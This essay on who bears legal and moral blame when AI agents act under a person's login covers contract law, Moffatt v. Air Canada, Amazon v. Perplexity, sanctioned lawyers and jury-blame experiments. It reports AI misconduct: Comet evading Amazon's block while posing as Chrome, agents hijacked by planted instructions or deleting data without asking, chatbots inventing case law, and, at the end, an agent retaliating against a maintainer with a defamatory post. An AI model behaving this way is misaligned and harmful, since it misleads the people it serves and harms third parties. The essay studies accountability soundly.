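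A second identity field would let the log name both the person and the agent, but it would not show how much each contributed. A log should not try to record percentages of fault, since these depend on what each party knew and should have done, but it can record who or what controlled each part of the action. Tesla's data recorded the accelerator position, the steering, the driver's hands and the alerts separately, so the lawyers on both sides could argue about each one. The log entry for the hypothetical 2 a.m. export would give a jury almost no evidence for dividing fault.

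## Court rulings on acts carried out by software

The Florida jury divided the fault between McGee and Tesla and could not assign any to Autopilot. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that an AI system is not a legal person under American tort law, the law on compensating people for harm. Nobody can sue it or collect money from it, so a court has to trace its actions to a person or a company. That person or company may not be the one named in the log, and the court's choice depends on the kind of law involved.

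### Contracts that software makes

Contract law has the clearest rule. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute adopted by every US state except New York, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can make a binding contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which includes the acts of the person's electronic agent, according to the drafters' comments. Under those comments, the program is a tool, and whoever uses it is responsible for the results.

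UETA therefore treats a program's actions as those of its user, not its developer. If a shopper's agent orders a sofa, the shopper has bought it. If an office manager's agent orders chairs for the office, the employer has usually bought them, because the manager was authorised to buy on its behalf. The seller's log may show only the manager's name, but that does not make the manager liable for the bill.

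The act lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program cancel the transaction if the program gave no chance to correct the error, and the individual promptly reports it and keeps no benefit. It has no matching rule for a person whose own agent makes the mistake. The drafters foresaw that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, and they left it to the courts to adapt.

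The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It lets the parties to a contract agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have no such agreement, it attributes an action to the person who uses the system to take that action, which means the buyer or seller, not the developer.

The Model Law also covers unexpected actions by an agent, such as ordering 5,000 chairs for an office of ten people. The seller cannot rely on that order if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it. An order for 12 chairs would probably stand. The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it.

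Both rules protect the other party to the deal. A seller cannot see how an order was produced, whereas the buyer chose to use the software, so it is reasonable for the buyer to bear the cost of most of the software's errors. This is a reason to hold the buyer to the contract, but it doesn't show that the buyer was careless.

### The airline's chatbot and the trader's program

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but the page it linked to stated that the airline did not give the discount after a trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the discount and sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada refused to pay.

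Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote in the February 2024 decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission". This was his reading of the argument, and the airline may not have put it so bluntly.

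Rivers held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. Rivers ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts. Nobody needed to identify the employee who had set up the chatbot, because Moffatt had dealt with the airline.

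A California statute in force since January 2026 rules out a version of this defence. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute covers individual users as well as companies, but it leaves them other defences. An employee whose agent followed a planted instruction could still argue that the attack was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault.

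Some legal questions depend on what a party knew, which is harder to determine when a program did the trading. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that its founder, Maxime Boonen, had written. In April 2017 a mistake at Quoine cut off the program that normally supplied the exchange with orders. B2C2's software could no longer work out a market price, so it used one that Boonen had set in advance, 10 bitcoin per unit of the currency ether, which was about 250 times the market price.

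Quoine's own software then forced two customers' accounts to buy at B2C2's price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it.

The majority decided what B2C2 had known by looking at the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, from the time he wrote the software until the trades took place. He had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 if market data ran out. He had not expected to profit from anyone's mistake, so the contracts were valid and Quoine had broken its agreement by cancelling them. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought the court should ask what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong.

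The court used Boonen's knowledge to decide his company's case but did not hold him personally liable. Its method also depended on the software being deterministic, which means it always produces the same output from the same input. Boonen's intentions could therefore apply to trades he never saw. But an AI agent chooses its own steps. The developer knows nothing about a particular company's sales database, and the employee may know little about how the agent works, so it is unclear whose state of mind a court should examine. Mance's question would be easier to apply to such an agent.

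### A customer's permission and a shopping agent

A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity is closer to the 2 a.m. export, because the agent works inside a customer's account. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes how the assistant works. When a customer asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The customer's browser, not Perplexity's servers, then sends the requests to Amazon.

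Amazon wants such agents to identify themselves. A browser normally identifies itself with a user-agent string, a short piece of text sent with each request. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome. According to the letter, Amazon asked Perplexity in August 2025 to identify the assistant and blocked it when Perplexity refused, but within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

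In the letter, Amazon argues that it must be able to recognise agents in order to monitor them and protect customers' data. It cites reports that attackers could hijack Comet with planted instructions, and complains that the assistant may miss the best price or delivery option. The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent* points out that Amazon also has a commercial motive, since shopping agents could threaten its advertising business.

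Earlier, in 2024, Perplexity had placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself instead of through the customers' own accounts. Amazon's records would presumably have shown Perplexity's accounts as the buyers. Kaba says this arrangement broke Amazon's terms and risked making returns difficult for customers, and that Perplexity agreed to stop.

Perplexity mainly argued that it never entered Amazon's systems. In a passage quoted in MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban*, it compared its Comet browser to Apple's Safari, reasoning that nobody would say Apple visits Amazon whenever a Safari user does. Perplexity added that even if it had accessed customers' accounts, the customers had authorised it to do so. Amazon replied that the customers were intermediaries between Perplexity and the store, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses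 Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*.

The Safari comparison is only partly convincing. Both browsers send requests from the customer's computer, but Apple does not look at the page and decide where to click. Amazon's description, however, understates the role of the customer, who wants the product, gives the instruction and pays.

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal act forbids accessing a computer "without authorization". On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial. Courthouse News quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, a customer could not give an agent access if the store objected. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May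 Violate State Federal Law* (2026) notes that Amazon's terms also confined agents to the public parts of its site.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the injunction during the appeal and threw it out on August 4, 2026. It reasoned that the act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, and that "whoever" means a person. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon, because the customer's browser had sent the requests.

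The main issue in the Perplexity case was access. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an earlier case that had seemed to favour Amazon, the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. But the judges in that case assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's computers and concentrated on whether it had permission.

The court also worried that if using the assistant counted as hacking, customers might face criminal charges for shopping with an AI browser. It applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in favour of the accused. The EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision because, in its view, big companies too often use the act to bully newcomers whose tools could help users.

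The ruling does not settle whether a customer's permission is enough. Because the court decided that Perplexity did not access Amazon, it did not need to decide whether Perplexity was authorised to. The court also did not create a general right for agents to stay anonymous. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and that Perplexity might still be liable on other grounds, including in tort. The result could also be different for an agent whose requests came directly from its developer's servers.

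Amazon asked for a rehearing and argued that the ruling weakened website owners' power to decide how agents may enter their systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. A software industry association supported the request, complaining of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for its actions, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). On September 10 the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

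Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, describes an amended complaint of September 21 that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The accusation could matter a lot if it concerns which servers contacted Amazon, since the August ruling depended on that. Amazon had also just blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, which Amazon says does not identify itself either. People who sent Muse to the store saw a notice saying that this violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

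A company can win a contract claim over access to its site even when a hacking claim fails. Ropes & Gray cites the case of hiQ, a data company that won a Ninth Circuit ruling that collecting public LinkedIn profiles was not hacking. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. In a footnote to the August ruling, the Ninth Circuit said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms for users.

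That footnote could expose customers to legal claims. In McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the decision leaves customers if Perplexity is not responsible. They are the ones who accessed the store, and they agreed to its conditions. Amazon could conceivably bring a claim against a customer whose agent failed to identify itself, even though Perplexity chose the user-agent string and the customer may never have heard of one. So far Amazon has directed its lawsuit at Perplexity.

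An Amazon log that names the customer would correctly record who accessed the store, as the Ninth Circuit used the word "accessed". It would not show whether the customer chose the product or only asked for a cheap kettle and let the assistant choose one.

### What a lawyer's signature means

Lawyers who file invented citations have a much weaker excuse. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz did his research with ChatGPT, which made up several court decisions. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without checking them. The two stood by the decisions even after the airline's lawyers and the judge could not find them. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on both lawyers and their firm.

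Castel faulted the lawyers for what they had vouched for and saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the claims. The lawyer must first make a reasonable inquiry, which includes looking up the cases.

This duty also applies to people who never used the AI tool. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a Morgan & Morgan lawyer used the firm's in-house AI tool to draft a motion, and eight of the nine cases it cited did not exist. Two other lawyers had signed the motion without reading it. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wyoming fined the drafter $3,000 and the other two $1,000 each.

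Holding the signers responsible seems fair. A few minutes' search of the databases lawyers use every day would have shown them that the cases did not exist, and they had the authority to delete a citation or refuse to sign. By 2025 they also had good reason to expect invented cases because *Mata* had made news around the world. Most importantly, lawyers know before they sign what their signature commits them to. The employee's name, by contrast, got into the 2 a.m. log because a database copied it from a token.

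The comparison suggests that an approval should count against an employee whose position is much like that of a lawyer with a draft. That describes someone who receives a short plan to export one named list and has time to read it and the power to say no, but not the marketing analyst who clicks through hundreds of requests.

Someone other than the signer can be responsible for a signed court filing. In 1989 the Supreme Court read an earlier version of Rule 11 as allowing sanctions only against the individual who signed, not the law firm. A 1993 amendment reversed this, and a firm now normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations. But courts can still sanction lawyers without sanctioning their firm. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from a case over citations that one of them had taken from ChatGPT. She relied on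 powers other than Rule 11 and did not sanction their firm, Butler Snow, because it had acted reasonably.

### The firm's liability and the employee's

Outside the courtroom, the injured party usually has more reason to pursue the company. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. For example, a delivery company has to pay when its driver carelessly hits a cyclist on the way to a customer, but probably not if the driver had borrowed the van for a weekend trip.

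The rule does not readily apply to AI agents, because software is not an employee. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A customer harmed by the 2 a.m. export would therefore have to show that a person or the company was at fault, or rely on another legal duty.

If the employee had carelessly pasted the token into a shared document, the company would probably be vicariously liable for that carelessness. If a planted instruction had caused the export, the employee might have done nothing wrong, in which case the company would not be vicariously liable. The customer could still sue the company for its own negligence, such as giving access to every customer record to an agent that reads the open web.

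An employee is still personally liable when the employer is vicariously liable. The careless driver is also liable to the cyclist, though injured people rarely sue someone who cannot pay. How much an employee could owe depends on the state. Suppose a leak costs a customer $100,000, and a jury assigns 90 percent of the fault to the company for its own security failures and 10 percent to the employee. Under proportionate liability, the employee owes $10,000. Under joint and several liability, which Nguyen and colleagues also describe, the customer could collect the full $100,000 from either the company or the employee.

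The company may also try to recover its payment from the employee. In *Lister v. Romford Ice* (1957), Britain's highest court allowed such a claim against a lorry driver who had run over his father at work. The decision was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to bring these claims except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. California law goes further and requires employers to cover losses employees incur as a direct result of doing their jobs.

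An employee is more likely to be dismissed than to lose a lawsuit. In most American states, an employer can dismiss someone without proving fault, so a manager may look at no evidence beyond a log entry. British law is stricter in ordinary misconduct cases. Under a test from *British Home Stores v. Burchell* (1978), the employer must genuinely believe that the employee committed the misconduct, have reasonable grounds for that belief and have carried out a reasonable investigation.

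An employer can pass this test and still be wrong about what happened. But where employees use agents, a manager who read one log line and never asked whether an agent had been running would struggle to show that the investigation was reasonable.

### The developer's liability under the new EU rules

The European Union has made it easier to claim compensation from a product's manufacturer. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

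For example, a defective agent might delete a family's photographs while organising files on their home computer. The directive covers the destruction of data that people do not use for professional purposes, so the family could claim the cost of restoring the files. It also covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property.

It would be much less useful after the 2 a.m. export. Only individuals can claim, so the company could not recover its lost business. Its customers could not claim for the loss of privacy alone and would need a different law, such as the EU's data protection rules, which allow claims against organisations that mishandle personal data.

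Two provisions bear directly on misplaced blame. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer rebuts that presumption. A rule like this would have helped the plaintiffs in the Tesla case, who had to recover the crash data themselves.

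Under the other provision, a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim because a third party also contributed to the harm. If an employee's vague request and a defect in the agent together injured a member of the public, the developer would owe full compensation. It could then try to recover some of the money from others under national law. A victim's own carelessness can still reduce the award.

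The directive does not let anyone sue an employee merely for using a defective product, though ordinary negligence law still applies. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people bring fault-based claims over AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

Australia is at an earlier stage. Its parliamentary committee on AI tabled its final report on November 24, 2026. Recommendation 22, as summarised by Neely (2026) in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, calls for legal frameworks that can hold a person or company accountable when an agent carries out a task for which that person or company would otherwise be responsible.

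This would rule out blaming the software, as Air Canada seemed to do. But "people or companies" leaves open the harder choice between them, and a government could satisfy the recommendation with a law that made a junior employee answer for an agent the company had configured. It would be better to ask who could have prevented the harm. Neely describes a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow in which an agent could issue refunds of less than $25. The agent issued an $18 refund, and a control outside the AI model blocked a $40 one. A company can set such a limit, but the employee whose name the agent uses often cannot.

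### Whether an individual user has had to answer

There is no known ruling from 2025 or 2026 in which a court held an individual user liable for something an AI agent did on its own initiative, and no documented case of an employer dismissing someone for that reason. The closest cases are those of the sanctioned lawyers, but they filed the documents themselves. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit said there was "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for agents like Perplexity's.

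The lack of rulings is weak evidence that users are safe from blame. People with money at stake tend to sue companies rather than individual users, and many disputes end in private settlements. An employee's dismissal seldom becomes public unless the employee challenges it, and employees who do not know that an agent's actions were logged under their name have little basis for a challenge.

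## Experiments on whom people blame

Because there are no court rulings on individual users of AI agents, the best evidence of how a jury might treat those users comes from experiments. In the most direct one, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases involving AI. Many who had blamed the AI shifted part of its share of the blame to the user or the victim after learning that the law cannot hold software at fault.

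### Where the AI's share of the fault went

Each participant judged two of four cases. In the first round, they divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that developed and deployed the AI, and the AI. In the second round, they divided it among only the victim, the user, and the company. In the third, they divided it among the same three parties again while a calculator displayed how much each would have to pay.

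In one case, as in the 2 a.m. export, the AI worked with a person's login. A restaurant owner and a neighbour who sold electronics online shared a server and a single password. The restaurant owner gave the AI this password and asked it to fix a slow website, without mentioning the neighbour's files. The AI found that the server was full, assumed that order data more than a week old was useless, and deleted it without asking. The neighbour lost $100,000. The server's log would presumably have shown only the shared account, so nobody could have learned from it whether the restaurant owner, the neighbour or the AI had deleted the data.

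Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both their cases, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some fault at least once. Participants faulted the AI much more often when the company's product had contributed to the harm. In the server case, one participant gave the AI 65 percent and the company nothing, reasoning that the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Participants who saw everyday AI systems as having minds were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI.

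In another case, an author emailed an unpublished novel to a friend, who uploaded it to an AI for feedback. The AI's company trained it on the text, other users got it to reproduce long passages, and the author lost a $100,000 book deal. Three participants divided the fault identically at first but then changed their answers in different ways.

| Division of fault, in percent | Victim | Company | User | AI |
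|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all three participants | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Second round, participant P167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | Excluded |
| Second round, participant P099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | Excluded |
| Second round, participant P033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | Excluded |

P167 gave the AI's entire share to the company. P099 kept the other parties in roughly the same proportions, so each share grew by about a sixth. P033 added 10 points to the user's share and 15 to the victim's, and reduced the company's.

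Participants blamed the AI in 97 sets of answers, each covering one person's view of one case. Nguyen and colleagues first compared these with what would have happened if the company had taken on the AI's whole share of the blame, as it did in P167's answer. Ignoring very small changes, part of the AI's share went to someone other than the company in 71 of the 97 sets. That part went to the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17.

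By this measure, P099 shifted blame to the user. But removing the AI left only 85 points, and scaling the other shares up proportionally to total 100 would by itself raise the user's share from 35 to about 41. Nguyen and colleagues therefore made a second comparison that counted only increases beyond this scaling. They left out two sets of answers that had given the AI all the fault, because there were no other shares to scale up. Only 26 of the remaining 95 sets still showed a shift to the user, the victim or both, and 16 of those included a shift to the user.

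American courts commonly use scaling to divide a bankrupt defendant's unpaid share, so it is a fairer test of whether jurors are biased against users. However, scaling does not change what the user would pay. If each defendant pays only their own share, P099's second answer would cost the user $41,000 instead of $35,000. Whether that is too much depends on whether the company should be held responsible for everything its AI does. One participant thought it should, writing that if a machine cannot be held accountable, "then its creator should bear the burden".

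No comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still included, so some participants may have changed their answers only because they reconsidered them. All the participants had university degrees, worked alone and heard no arguments from lawyers. Most assigned no blame to the AI, so they had none to reassign.

Participants' answers were less arbitrary than P033's might suggest. Nguyen and colleagues also asked whether each party should have prevented the harm and whether it could have. When participants thought one party had more of this duty and ability than another, they gave that party at least as much fault in 84 percent of comparisons, against 58 percent when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. They were much less consistent about the size of the shares, giving two parties with the same duty and ability shares within 10 points of each other only 37 percent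 of the time. Jurors who know what an employee could have prevented may therefore rank the employee sensibly against the company but still give the employee too large a share.

In the third round, knowing the financial consequences rarely changed the outcome. One participant, after learning that a victim with half the fault would receive nothing, lowered the victim's share from 50 to 49 percent and kept the explanation almost word for word. But answers crossed a legal threshold in this way in only 10 of 258 sets, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned rules without thresholds.

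Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who handle generative AI carelessly. This would protect victims when jurors shift blame to a user who cannot pay. It could also hurt a user with some savings, who might have to pay the company's share and then try to recover it from the company.

### What the user asked for

The user's instructions can reverse the result. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants from Britain and the United States read about an AI assistant that had hacked hundreds of bank accounts. They rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame one party more without blaming another less.

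In the first experiment, a user named Henry Brown asked the AI assistant only to "generate money quickly", and the assistant chose hacking by itself. The 50 participants gave the assistant an average blame score of 78.4 and Brown 45. They also rated the assistant as better able than Brown to foresee the outcome.

The second experiment compared three versions of the story. When Brown had told the AI to break into the accounts, he scored 86.7 and the AI 47.4. When he had asked only for money, the scores were close to those in the first experiment. In the third version, he had told the AI that he wanted funds for a political campaign but had not asked it for anything, and it had decided for itself to seek money and influence. Brown still scored 49.4, and the AI scored 73.2.

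That last score is troubling, because someone who mentions a plan to a chatbot can hardly foresee a bank robbery. Individual ratings in these experiments varied widely, so an average near 50 does not mean that everyone half-blamed him. But some participants must have blamed Brown heavily for an act he had not requested and had no practical chance to stop.

Brown's blame score was about 37 points higher when he had ordered the hacking than when he had only asked for money, but the bank's log would probably have looked the same in all three versions. An investigator would therefore need to see his instructions to judge him fairly.

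Carro and Lagnado then reversed the roles: the AI told a person to hack the accounts, and the person did it. Participants blamed the person more, scoring the person 86.5 and the AI 57.2. People may assume that a human can refuse an order more freely than software can. The gap was much wider when the AI asked only for money and the person chose to hack, with scores of about 94 for the person and 25 for the AI.

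Two further experiments changed who else appeared in the story. One added a developer that had released the AI without running security tests. Participants blamed Brown less, even though in this version he had also left the AI unsupervised. Their view of the AI hardly changed. The other experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Brown's average score was 28.2, compared with 49.7 when the AI was a single system.

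Brown's conduct was the same in the one-part and two-part versions. Different people took part in the two experiments, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that how much people blame a user depends partly on how many other possible causes they hear about. Readers might therefore blame an employee more if an incident report mentions only the employee and "the AI" than if it also describes the developer's missing tests.

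### When the human and the machine both make mistakes

Brown was not supervising the assistant as it worked, but Rafaela Vasquez and George McGee were supposed to watch the road while software drove, and both failed to. Awad, Levine and colleagues studied failures shared by driver and car in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020).

Participants read stories in which a car with a main driver and a backup driver killed a pedestrian. Either driver could be a human or a machine, and the backup could override the main driver. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the backup swerved into the pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed the backup in these stories, whether it was a human or a machine.

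In other stories, the main driver made a mistake and the backup failed to correct it. On a measure that combined blame with causal responsibility, participants in the first two experiments now rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine. The machine and its maker scored 57.2 when a machine drove with a human as backup and 68 when both drivers were machines, although the machine at the wheel made the same mistake in both cases.

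Some of that drop is unsurprising, because a car with two machine drivers has no human to share the blame. But the human's duty to supervise cannot explain the whole result, because participants also blamed the machine less when the human was driving and the machine was supervising as the backup.

The size of the difference is less certain. It was under 3 points in the largest of the five experiments, which had 2,000 participants, and under 4 in one where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may underreact to faulty automation and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed. The Key Largo verdict is a partial counterexample, because the jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla and added punitive damages.

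Other studies have found that people have no preference for blaming humans, or that they prefer to blame machines. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three experiments with 628 participants, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, human or machine, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver* describes research on partly automated cars led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University. It found that people were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the driver.

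In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants recognised that the driver had become less able to avoid the crash but still primarily blamed the driver. This result comes closest to Elish's moral crumple zone. But in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found that people shifted blame from the human to others when the human was less involved or did not know about the programming that led to the harm.

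| Study | Situation | Whom participants blamed more |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and Lagnado | User asks for money, and AI chooses to hack | The AI |
| Carro and Lagnado | User orders the hacking | The user |
| Awad and colleagues | Human and machine share the driving, and only one errs | Whoever erred |
| Awad and colleagues | Human and machine share the driving, and both err | The human |
| Meier and colleagues | Human and machine act independently | Whoever broke a norm |
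| Society for Risk Analysis | Partly automated car crashes | The automation and its maker |
| *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* | Automation makes the crash harder for the driver to avoid | The driver |

Sorting the stories by who did something wrong resolves much of the disagreement. When only one party errs or chooses the harmful act, participants mostly blame that party, whether it is a person or a machine. Examples include Brown's vague request, the backup driver who swerves, and the norm-breakers in Meier and colleagues' stories.

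The results conflict mainly when the human and the machine are both at fault. Awad and colleagues described a human and a machine whose job was to correct each other, whereas Meier and colleagues described two that acted independently. Someone who agreed to watch a machine may seem responsible for its mistakes as well as their own. That would help explain why people judged human backups more harshly, but not why they were lenient toward machine backups. It also would not explain Liu's result, which also concerned cars with a supervising driver. People may distrust automated cars in general and blame the human more only when a story spells out the human's mistake, but this is a guess.

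An employee who starts an agent at 6 p.m. and goes home is more like Brown than Vasquez. If company policy requires the employee to monitor the agent, the employee's position becomes closer to Vasquez's, even when monitoring is impractical. A company could therefore increase an employee's share of the blame by requiring supervision in its rules, without giving the employee any more control.

### Radiologists who overrule a recorded warning

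A record of what the AI found sometimes counts against the person. According to the review article *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals permanently record an AI's findings on their stored scans. If a radiologist dismisses a finding that turns out to be right, the patient's lawyer may be able to show the jury both opinions.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 laypeople judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56 percent sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, compared with half when an AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it.

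The higher figure is partly justified, because a correct warning gives the radiologist a specific reason to look again. But participants knew the AI had been right, which the radiologist could not have known at the time. A warning gives radiologists less reason to doubt their own reading if the AI also flags many healthy scans, and a record of one finding does not show how often it does. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, thinks people tend to assume AI is always right.

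Among participants who read that both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share whose verdict favored the patient fell from half to a third when they also learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. A record of an agent's advice would be fairer to the person who rejected it if it also showed how often such advice is wrong.

Bernstein's team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affected how people judged them. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, in which 282 participants read about a radiologist who found no bleeding on a scan that an AI had correctly flagged. The mistake and the resulting brain damage were the same in both versions of the case. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, nearly 75 percent of participants thought the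 radiologist had failed in their duty of care. When the radiologist had read it once before seeing the flag and again afterwards, 53 percent thought so.

A second reading is evidence of care, so the milder judgment seems reasonable. Reading twice would help a real radiologist only if the hospital's records showed both readings, and a log that kept only the final report would omit the first. AJMC (2026), a medical publication, notes that the experiment cannot predict the outcome of lawsuits, and that reading twice might not help when the AI misses the problem.

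Disagreeing with an AI does not always make a doctor look worse. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) told participants about a cancer patient who suffered harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings from 1,202 American adults.

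| Dose the patient received | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Doctors were rated about 0.4 points higher for choosing a dose, whether standard or unusual, when the AI had recommended it. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who rejected its advice were therefore rated clearly worse than those who accepted it. When it recommended the unusual dose, the two groups were rated about the same, because the benefit of following the AI roughly equaled the benefit of following normal practice. German doctors, who often serve as court experts, also rated a colleague as less reasonable for rejecting advice to provide standard care.

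This gives people an incentive to agree with software. Grayson Baird, who co-authored the radiology experiments, warns that radiologists may avoid disagreeing with an AI because the disagreement will be used against them if they are wrong, and that patients may undergo unnecessary tests as a result. An employee whose agent logs every recommendation could face similar pressure to approve a doubtful plan, because following the agent would be easier to defend later than overruling it.

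### An identity field has not been tested

No published experiment appears to have tested whether changing the identity field in a log changes whom people blame. Participants in these studies learned from a story what the human and the machine had done. Brown's story, for instance, began with investigators confirming that an AI had hacked the bank. A manager who opens the 2 a.m. log has no such explanation and may not realise that an agent was involved.

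To test the effect, researchers could give managers files on the customer list export that differ only in the log entry. Some managers would see only the employee's name, and others would also see the agent's identifier. The researchers could ask the managers whom they blame, then tell them what the employee had requested and ask again.

Existing results suggest that the agent's identifier would help the employee at first, because Brown's blame fell when the story included other possible causes. Some of that benefit might disappear once managers considered that the agent could not be disciplined or made to pay, as happened when Nguyen and colleagues removed the AI from their participants' choices. The second set of answers would also show whether managers who had first seen only the employee's name still blamed the employee after learning that the request had been harmless.

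## Agents whose owner cannot be identified

Some records name an agent but not the person who runs it. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent had a name, a profile and a blog, but Shambaugh could not find out who ran it.

### What the account revealed

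MJ Rathbun was an AI agent that ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. It worked through an account on GitHub, where programmers share code and propose changes to each other's projects. The account was created on January 31, according to the Longterm Wiki, and the agent proposed a change to matplotlib on February 10.

The change would have made the software slightly faster. Shambaugh rejected it because Matplotlib requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the new code, and because its maintainers had reserved this task for beginners. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts about the affair, the agent responded by looking up his past work and personal information. It then published an article that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact.

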